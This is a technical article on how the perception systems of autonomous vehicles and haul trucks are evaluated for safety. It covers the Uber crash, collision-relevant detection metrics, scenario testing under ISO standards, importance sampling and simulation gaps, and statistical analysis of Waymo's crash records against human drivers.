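The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only about 22 metres from the pedestrian. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a feature Uber had added because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. The design then called for only a gradual slowdown, because braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. The car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

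The operator was the main safeguard, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the factory-fitted braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed ideal sensors.

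A standard detection score would not have revealed the problem with predicting her path. An evaluator who ignored class labels would have counted her as detected for more than five seconds, while one who required the label "pedestrian" would have counted a miss throughout. The missing requirement was that the software keep an object's motion history when its label changes. After the crash, Uber changed its software to do this and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

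### Which scores predict collisions

Average precision (AP) has several weaknesses as a safety measure. It does not account for where a missed object is or how long the miss lasts, and it averages over confidence thresholds although the vehicle runs at only one. It can also give the same score to a box placed 2 metres too far away and one placed 2 metres too near, although only the first leads the planner to brake late.

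Researchers have proposed three main kinds of replacement. The simplest gives nearby objects more weight, for example in proportion to 1 / distance. *USC* (2022) introduced a more elaborate kind, which checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no further away than the object. The third kind, in *EPSM* (2025), considers the time to collision, the time to the closest encounter and the severity of a possible crash.

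Kaul and colleagues instead convert each miss into the braking it would demand. For a stationary object at distance R, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

If the system first reports a person at 40 metres, the car in the earlier table has to brake at 2.7 m/s², which is easy. The haul truck would need 3.7 m/s² but can brake at only 2 m/s², so the same late detection causes a collision. On two road datasets, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul's group chose for a critical error. Those thresholds are for cars, and the result suggests that most errors in a plain count have little effect on safety.

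The third approach runs the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far the two plans differ. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), people agreed with such a measure more often than with standard detection scores, but this does not show that the measure predicts collisions.

Two groups used driving simulations to test how well detection scores correlate with collisions. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) describes running 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car and counting its collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar comparison from the group's earlier work. The table gives the strength of each score's correlation with collisions, where 1 is perfect. The nuScenes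 score combines average precision (AP) with errors in position, size, heading and speed.

| Measure | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| AP weighted by 1 / distance | 0.955 | not tested |
| nuScenes score combined with USC | not tested | 0.925 |
| Average difference between plans | 0.770 | not tested |
| Difference between the plans' end points | 0.653 | not tested |

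AP did much better in the first study than its critics would expect. Schreier's 16 detectors came from eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end. Including the half-trained versions probably widened the range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. With only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for AP's correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the advantage of distance weighting is uncertain. Still, both studies found that measures emphasising nearby or badly placed objects predicted collisions better than AP, although Liao's group was testing a measure it had designed itself.

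The poor results for the planner-based measures are more surprising. This is probably because the measures treat all differences between plans alike, so a needless slowdown can count as much as a failure to brake. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner, and another might respond to different errors. Their results are a reason not to rely on these two measures alone, but they don't rule out other ways of using the planner.

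Liao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that accuracy and safety can diverge. They retrained SparseDrive, the end-to-end planner from the Boston and Singapore tests, with a penalty that gives more weight to the side of each object nearest the car. Its collision rate, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its nuScenes detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer choosing by detection score would therefore have picked the version that collided more often. The test counted collisions by comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, so the other vehicles could not react.

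A high correlation helps a developer rank detectors, but it does not supply the miss rate that the derivation requires. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) comes closer by counting how often a simulated car fails to brake when it should and how often it brakes hard without need. Its method tests how the planner responds to hypothetical objects and uses the results to decide where in the image the detector should look. The method produced fewer needless hard-braking events than any other perception system tested, over 155 routes each driven with three random seeds. The paper describes this as evidence about braking behaviour, not driving safety, and in the test a route follower that could not detect other road users did the steering.

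## Testing before release: scenarios, simulation and the search for rare failures

A developer who requires the haul truck to report 99% of people by the time they are 62 metres away needs to test whether it does. The tests have to represent the people, weather and roads in the ODD and find failures too rare to turn up by chance.

### From an ODD to a test

A description of operating conditions such as "city streets in daylight and light rain" is too vague to test against. The standard ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) breaks operating conditions into a hierarchy of attributes with three main categories. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include rain, snow, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself.

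The standard also distinguishes the ODD, which describes the system, from the target operational domain, which describes where somebody wants to use it. If that place has fog and the ODD excludes fog, the vehicle needs a way to recognise the fog and stop safely. Developers therefore need tests inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) turns attributes into tests at three levels of detail. For a pedestrian, they might look like this:

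1. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A person steps out from behind a parked van in the rain.
2. A logical scenario adds ranges. The car travels at 30 to 50 km/h, the person walks at 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second, and 1 to 20 millimetres of rain fall per hour.
3. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as 42 km/h, 1.4 metres per second and 10 millimetres per hour.

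Recorded traffic can supply realistic ranges for speeds and distances. The association also wants engineers to describe rain by its physical effects, such as weaker sensor signals and less tyre grip.

ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) describes how to develop and use these scenarios. Developers identify risk factors, derive critical scenarios from them, choose concrete tests, assign each test to a suitable platform and evaluate the results. The standard covers only limited-access highways, not city streets or haul roads. Its scenario analysis also deliberately excludes the weaknesses of a particular implementation, such as a learning algorithm's failure to classify an object correctly. Developers have to find those by analysing the system itself, and the standard refers them to ISO 21448 for this. A regulator can therefore use one catalogue of scenarios for every manufacturer, but passing those tests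 is incomplete evidence that a neural network is safe.

The Japanese framework has a similar limit. It derives its perception scenarios from the physics of each sensor, which helps identify some causes of failure that engineers could easily overlook. For example, an uneven load can tilt a vehicle and change where its sensors point, which could happen to a haul truck on any trip. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association argues that physical principles produce a finite and systematically comprehensive set of scenarios. That is plausible for the sensors, because a laser pulse can weaken in only a limited number of ways, but much less plausible for the network that interprets their data. A detector might miss a person carrying a sheet of plywood in clear daylight, and engineers could not predict that from the physics of the camera.

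### Counting what the tests cover

Suppose a mine describes its ODD with ten attributes: dust, light, rainfall, gradient, road surface, payload, object type, object position, object colour and nearby traffic. If each has four levels, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. The number of tests needed to "cover" them depends on what has to appear in at least one test.

| What has to appear | How many there are | Tests needed, at least |
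|---|---|---|
| Every level of every attribute | 40 | 4 |
| Every pair of levels | 720 | 16 |
| Every set of three levels | 7,680 | 64 |
| Every complete combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Four well-chosen tests could therefore support a claim of 100% coverage. Covering every pair of conditions is a much better standard. On the mock-mine track, darkness and dust together impaired the cameras far more than either did alone, and a pairwise test set has to include that pair. It may still omit the combination of darkness, dust and dark clothing. Testing a combination once also proves little if the detector fails there only sometimes, because a detector that misses one person in ten will pass nine times in ten.

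Random sampling instead limits the share of combinations that could fail. If 3,000 randomly drawn combinations all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of all combinations fail. Out of a million combinations, that could still leave about 1,000 failures, and the test does not identify them. If every combination was equally likely to be drawn, the 0.1% is a share of combinations, not of working hours, so a failure limited to dusty nights could still affect a large part of every night shift.

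Better sampling can still save effort. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes using a relatively small number of strategically chosen cases to measure performance across a wide variety of traffic conditions. This works well for measuring average performance, but a small sample cannot rule out a failure that occurs only in a few combinations of conditions.

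ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the definition of the operational design domain (ODD). The result depends on how the definition treats unlisted attributes. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two conventions in ASAM OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODD definitions. A restrictive definition excludes everything it does not mention, and a permissive one includes it. If a mine's definition does not mention bushfire smoke, the truck may not operate in smoke under the restrictive convention but may under the permissive one, probably without having been tested in it.

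Experts also find it hard to write down how attributes depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Suppose a vehicle has driven at 60 km/h in clear air and at 20 km/h in dense fog. Two separate ranges, one for speed and one for fog, would wrongly include 60 km/h in dense fog. The method avoids this by placing a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition and combining them:

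α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

Here αᵢ(x) is the closeness of condition x to recording i, on a scale from 0 to 1. A condition with closeness 0.6 to one recording, 0.5 to another and 0 to the rest scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold set with separate data.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation problem. In a vehicle programme, it could show which conditions have and have not been tested, but only for attributes recorded as numbers. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores using vision-language models to describe driving scenes by ISO 34503 attributes, which could reduce labelling work. But if such a model overlooks thin fog, the coverage count will be wrong in the conditions that most need testing.

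### What each kind of test shows about perception

Developers test in simulation, on closed tracks, and on public roads or working sites. The proposed global rules described in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) would require all three types of testing for road vehicles.

Many simulations give the planner a correct list of nearby objects. They can show that a car brakes for a pedestrian on that list, but they do not test whether it would have detected the pedestrian. To test perception, a simulation must produce camera images, lidar points and radar echoes for the detector to interpret. Its main advantage is control, since a developer can repeat one crossing with the pedestrian in a hundred kinds of clothing without putting anyone at risk.

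On a closed track, developers can test real sensors while knowing exactly where every object is. If a truck approaches a mannequin 300 times and has always reported it by the time it is 62 metres away, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% in those conditions. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but 300 approaches to one mannequin, in the same jacket and against the same fence, are closer to one test repeated 300 times. Mannequins may also differ from people in how they move, reflect radar and give off heat.

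Recordings from public roads and working mines capture the real mixture of people, weather and clutter, but they do not come with labels showing what the detector should have found. If the detector misses a person and the vehicle passes her safely, the log contains no entry for her. Annotators can search the recordings for such cases. Software can also identify late detections. Once the detector has found a rock at 20 metres, for example, the software can trace it back through earlier frames to check whether it was already visible at 80 metres. This method cannot reveal objects that the system never finds. If a mine keeps people out of its trucks' paths, even thousands of hours of operation will provide almost no evidence of how well the system detects people.

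Sensor recordings are still useful after a software change, because engineers can run the new detector on the same data. The replay becomes less informative after the point where the new version would have braked or steered differently, since the sensors would then have recorded a different scene.

### Failures with a probability of one in a million

Suppose a system fails in one of every million scenarios, drawn at random from normal operation. If a developer runs n scenarios and counts the failures, the relative standard error of the estimated probability p is

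relative error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

Estimating a failure rate with an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, because the random variation in a count of 100 is about 10. If one run in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number by running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality and then correcting for it:

estimated p = (1/n) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

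fail(xᵢ) is 1 if scenario xᵢ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the scenario's probability in real operation, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test programme, called the proposal. The fraction is the same kind of weight used earlier to correct the mix of compacts and pickups when a detector moved to a new region.

For example, suppose the system fails only when a person in dark clothes crosses behind a cloud of spray. Such a crossing occurs in one scenario in 100,000, and the system fails in 10% of them, so the overall probability of failure is one in a million. The developer makes half of all tests crossings of this kind and weights each failure by 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. About 5% of the tests end in failure, so the estimate is 0.05 × 0.00002 = 0.000001, which matches the true probability. Reaching a relative error of 10% now takes about 1,900 tests instead of 100 million.

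The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the detector also misses white trailers against a low sun, and does so four times per million scenarios. The true failure probability is then five per million. If the test programme contains no low sun, its estimate will stay at one per million however many tests the developer runs, and the small statistical error will make that wrong estimate look precise.

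Leaving the other scenarios in at a low rate makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average over many test programmes, but most individual programmes may still underestimate the failure rate. Suppose half of the tests include spray and the other half follow the natural mix of all other conditions. In 1,900 tests, the chance of at least one low-sun failure is about 0.4%, so the developer will almost always get an estimate near one per million, which is five times too low. In the rare programme that includes such a failure, its weight of 2 raises the estimate above one in a thousand.

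### Traffic trained to cause crashes

An engineer can choose the proposal by hand for one pedestrian and one cloud of spray. In traffic, each of several nearby vehicles can brake, accelerate or change lanes at every moment, and few of the resulting sequences lead to a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose the proposal in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The surrounding vehicles drive as recorded human drivers do, except that the network occasionally makes one of them cut in or brake at a dangerous moment. The importance-sampling weights then correct for how unlikely these manoeuvres are in real traffic.

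Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled with this task because almost all of its training data showed uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues kept only the moments when a crash was close and joined them together. In one demonstration, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. An agent trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all of them made no progress.

The table shows how many test drives were needed to narrow the 90% confidence interval for the crash rate to ±30% of the estimate.

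| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

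The result for the short highway is the best supported because Feng and colleagues also simulated about 234 million drives there in ordinary traffic, with one crash per 6.3 million drives. In the trained traffic, about one drive in 310 ended in a crash, and weighting produced an estimate that agreed with the ordinary rate. The larger reductions for the real car lack a comparable check because nobody can run 25 million drives on a track.

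The study also gives an example of a misleading proposal. When the network gathered its own training data as it learned, the finished test environment underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues solved this by gathering the data with a separate, fixed policy. They recognised the error because they knew the correct rate from ordinary simulation. A developer testing a much safer car might not have that rate for comparison.

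The experiments provide limited evidence about perception. They varied the road layout and other vehicles' movements, but not the weather. On the tracks, a real Lincoln running Autoware responded to virtual traffic, which cannot reflect a laser pulse. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of "behavioural competency", meaning the car's driving decisions. They suggest extending the method to weather by collecting large amounts of real data. A developer would also need to know how often spray, low sun and dark clothing occur together, and need a simulator that turns each combination into realistic sensor data.

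### What followed, and searches that do not give a rate

*TeraSim* (2025) builds this kind of traffic into a simulator that can produce several unlikely events in sequence. Because the traffic reacts to the vehicle under test, the simulator can expose different weaknesses in different vehicles, including some that a fixed list of scenarios might miss.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) deals with the risk of a bad proposal. At each step, one selected vehicle chooses its manoeuvre from a mixture of two distributions, one based on natural driving and one favouring manoeuvres that a simplified model, or surrogate, rates as dangerous. The natural part keeps manoeuvres in the tests even if the surrogate wrongly rates them as harmless, which protects against leaving out a failure region completely. A short test programme may still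 miss the region, as the low-sun example shows.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes an earlier method that estimates an upper bound on the probability of failure. It trains a network to draw a boundary around the failures, with errors that should only make the enclosed region too large, then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region. The estimate may be too high, but for a safety case that is better than an unnoticed underestimate.

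Other methods look for failures without estimating how often they happen. A typical search runs a few hundred scenarios, fits a surrogate model that predicts how close new scenarios would come to a crash, tests those predicted to come closest and updates the surrogate. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a less dangerous scenario to avoid getting stuck near the first crash it finds. According to the paper, searches guided by surrogates depend heavily on the surrogate's accuracy, and testing modules separately can miss failures of the whole system. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes newer approaches that steer learned traffic models towards collisions or use large language models to write paths that lead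 to a collision.

These searches help engineers find defects to fix, but the number of failures they find is hard to interpret. If a search finds 500 crashes, all of them may come from one defect. If it finds none, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed the scenarios that cause crashes. A crash that requires three drivers to behave in ways nobody has recorded may not justify a design change.

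### Simulated sensors

Applying any of these methods to perception requires artificial sensor data. Developers produce it in three ways, and many combine them.

The oldest way to simulate sensor data is rendering. Designers build three-dimensional models of roads, vehicles and people, and a graphics engine calculates what a camera would record. For lidar, the software traces each beam to the first surface it hits and calculates the echo from the distance and reflectivity. Every object's position is known exactly, so nobody has to label the data by hand. But the models take work to build and are usually cleaner and more repetitive than real streets. A mine would need its own models of berms, spilled ore and excavators.

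Reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. Software adjusts a three-dimensional representation of the scene until images rendered from it match the recorded ones. Two common representations are neural radiance fields, in which a network stores the colour and density at each point, and Gaussian splats, which are millions of small, soft-edged blobs. The developer can then move the vehicle a metre to the left or add a pedestrian. The textures and clutter come from a real place, but large changes of viewpoint tend to produce blurred or distorted surfaces because the method has little information about those the original sensors did not record. An added pedestrian also needs shadows and lighting that fit the scene.

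The newest approach uses world models, networks trained on large amounts of driving video to predict what the sensors will record next, given the vehicle's actions. In February 2026, Waymo announced one that builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera and lidar data together. A developer can use such a model to simulate a flooded street or an animal on a freeway without waiting for a vehicle to encounter one.

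That flexibility makes the results harder to use as evidence. The world model may generate a pedestrian who fades out after a second, in which case a detector that stops reporting her is correct. It may generate fog that looks convincing but weakens the lidar signal by the wrong amount. If it was trained on the same fleet's recordings as the detector, both may handle the same rare objects poorly. Importance sampling also requires the real probability of each scenario, which a text prompt for a flooded street does not provide. For now, generated scenes are better suited to finding possible failures than to estimating a failure rate.

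### Measuring the gap between simulated and real detections

Measured gaps can be large, as they were for the simulated coal-mine scans and the artificial fog. The coal-mine result concerns simulation used for training rather than testing, and a simulator could be good enough for one but not the other.

The most direct check is to reproduce real encounters in simulation and run the same detector on both versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer records 1,000 encounters with people on a track and rebuilds each one in the simulator.

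| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found in reality | 960 | 10 |
| Missed in reality | 18 | 12 |

The simulator reproduced only 12 of the 30 real misses, and 10 of its 22 misses did not happen in reality, although the overall miss rates were similar (3.0% in reality and 2.2% in simulation). A search for failures in this simulator would therefore overlook most of the real ones, and almost half of the failures it found would not occur in reality.

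The paired encounters can also correct a larger simulation:

estimated real miss rate = simulated miss rate in the large set + (real − simulated miss rate in the paired set)

If the detector misses 2.0% of people in 100,000 further simulated encounters, the corrected estimate is 2.0% + (3.0% − 2.2%) = 2.8%. The paired set contains 28 disagreements, which give the correction a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. An estimate from the 1,000 real encounters alone has almost the same error, so the 100,000 simulated ones add little precision. If the simulator had reproduced 21 of the real misses and added only one of its own, the error would fall to about 0.3 points. The value of the simulation therefore depends on how closely it agrees with reality in individual encounters, which cannot be worked out from the two overall miss rates.

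An uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points is 5,000 times as large as a failure probability of one in a million. Importance sampling reduces the error from running too few tests, but not the error from an inaccurate simulator. Cutting the number of runs by a factor of 2,000 therefore does not cut the uncertainty about the real vehicle by the same factor.

Real tests can still estimate such small probabilities if they concentrate on the right condition. In the spray example, 1,000 independent track runs in realistic spray would measure the 10% failure rate to within about 1 percentage point. Because spray scenarios make up one in 100,000, the resulting uncertainty in the overall failure probability is 0.01 × 0.00001, or one in ten million, which is a relative error of 10%. This method needs no simulation, but it does depend on knowing how often people in dark clothes cross behind spray, and it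 does not cover failures in any other condition.

Developers can also check the simulated signals before a detector processes them. For lidar, they can place a panel of known reflectivity at several distances, in clear air and in fog, and compare the measured echoes with the simulated ones. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's guidelines for this kind of validation set general requirements for each sensor and further requirements for each disturbance the simulator must reproduce. Their scenarios include raindrop reflections for lidar, overexposure and lost contrast for cameras, and echoes that reach the radar via the road surface. ISO 34502 has an annex on qualifying virtual test platforms.

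Passing these checks justifies using a simulator only for the conditions and sensors they covered. A simulator validated in rain may be inaccurate in mine dust, because dust grains scatter light differently from raindrops. The comparison with real detections also applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. A retrained network may respond to rendering artefacts that the previous version ignored and that a person would not notice, so the developer has to repeat at least some of the paired tests after each retraining.

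## What accident-free distance proves, and where it stops proving it

Every mile a vehicle drives in service tests it with real sensors among real people, and no simulator has to be validated first. Developers therefore often cite distance driven as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the type of accident is and on whether future miles will resemble past ones.

### The zero-failure bound

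Suppose a vehicle has accidents at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and each accident is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without one is

P(no accident in n miles) = e^(−λn)

If the true rate were λ or worse, a clean record of n miles would have at most this probability. Setting the probability equal to 1 − C, where C is the desired confidence, and solving for n gives

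n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost 3, so the required distance is about 3 / λ. Conversely, n miles without an accident support a claim that the accident rate is below 3 / n per mile.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 2.996 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the equivalent claim.

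The 95% means that a fleet with a worse death rate would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that the fleet is 95% likely to be safe.

With one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two it would need 578 million. Showing that the fleet is better than human drivers would take even more miles, and RAND estimated 5 billion for a 20% improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate and similar ones use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula above.

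### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's Safety Impact page is the primary source for the widely repeated claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The counts in this table are derived from each percentage and the number of crashes avoided, which the page also gives. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human rate as exact.

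| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks cases as "unknown" when it cannot get the report before publication. If three of these unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, which is still large. The 82% figure is more reliable.

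Waymo's earlier peer-reviewed studies found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two, both by Kusano and colleagues. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found that the rate of injury crashes was 80% lower and the rate of police-reported crashes 55% lower. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newest data show the same pattern for injury crashes.

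| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles colliding sideways | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The 88 crashes include those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car and those in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The counts reflect the whole service, including maps, planning and remote assistance, so the perception system's miss rate cannot be calculated from them.

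### How Waymo builds the human comparison

Waymo derives its human crash rates in five steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where it operates.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses and leaves out freeways.
3. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. A crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, whereas a robotaxi usually crashes with a vehicle from outside its fleet. The US had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing Waymo's vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.
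4. It weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because dense districts generally have higher crash rates.
5. For injury crashes, it adds an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of the total.

The last step divides the human rate by 0.68, based on an estimate that police reports contain only 68% of human injury crashes, which raises the rate by 47%. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities, so the national estimate could be too high or too low for the cities where it operates. It applies no such correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments.

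### How well the result survives its critics

Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures. Its crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires by law, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The mileage is harder to check because Waymo discloses it voluntarily, but Waymo would have had to overstate it more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction if there were no real reduction.

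The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Given random variation in the 64 crashes, the 68% reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. This range does not account for errors in deciding which crashes were reportable. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

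IIHS still relied on Waymo's mileage. It could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage, and its president said that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes. But a company's vehicles could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

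Underreporting of human crashes mostly makes Waymo look worse by comparison. Companies have had to report minor contacts that a private driver would ignore, such as scraping the underside of the car. IIHS judged only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes in its cleaned data serious enough for a person to report. A raw total of robotaxi crashes is therefore of little use unless the same threshold is applied to robotaxi and human crashes.

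A stronger objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that part of the reduction may come from the braking technology rather than from better driving decisions. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than recent models with driver assistance. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. No comparable result exists for sober, attentive drivers because, as Waymo points out, nobody records how many miles they drive.

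The mix of roads could also favour Waymo. Excluding freeways from the human data and weighting by location remove much of this bias, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage is an annual average. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison could make Waymo look better or worse depending on when its cars drive. The result also cannot support claims about freeways, where Waymo paused its service in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones.

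Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, although that rate includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo's distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it was not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 newspaper report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell and was killed by another car. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but a fair comparison has to count this death because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes involving drivers who did nothing wrong.

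### A small part of a large record

Even when a fleet's total distance is large, the evidence about a particular place can be thin. Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, based on no such crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. The zero-failure bound is 3 / 8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The evidence from Atlanta is already strong for injuries of any severity, with 7 crashes where human drivers would have had about 56.

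A crash-free record is also weaker evidence of safety in weather the fleet rarely encounters. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a serious crash, 1% of them in snow. The whole record supports a rate below 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. But only one million of those miles were in snow, and no serious crashes over that distance is still consistent with a rate of about 3 per million miles, 100 times as high.

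Suppose the company opens in a city where 20% of driving is in snow. The old record is consistent with all the risk lying in snow, so the rate in the new city could be as high as 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per million miles. That is 20 times the figure the full record seemed to support, even though the vehicle has not changed. The fleet would need 100 million accident-free miles in snow to bring the bound for snow down to 0.03 per million.

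If the fleet had never driven in snow, the bound would be 3 / 0, so the record would set no limit. Waymo notes that none of its cities has appreciable snowfall, so neither side of its comparison includes driving in snow. An accident-free record in snow is also weaker evidence than its mileage suggests if few pedestrians were out, because the detector may have had few chances to miss one.

### Adding what was known before the first mile

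The zero-failure bound leaves out evidence from design reviews, simulations and track tests. Bayesian inference can include this evidence through a prior, a probability distribution over possible accident rates, and then update the prior with the road record. When the record contains few or no accidents, however, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify in detail.

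Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to autonomous vehicles. In this version, the assessor states an engineering goal ε for the death rate, the probability θ that the vehicle already meets that goal, and the lowest death rate that is physically plausible given hazards such as a burst tyre. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

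If the claim is that the death rate is no higher than p, and there have been no deaths, the worst-case prior contains only two possibilities. With probability θ the vehicle exactly meets the goal, and otherwise its rate is barely above p. A vehicle that only just fails the claim is the hardest kind to expose by driving. After n miles, the confidence in the claim is

confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

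Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal at one-hundredth of that.

| Prior probability that the vehicle meets the goal | Death-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

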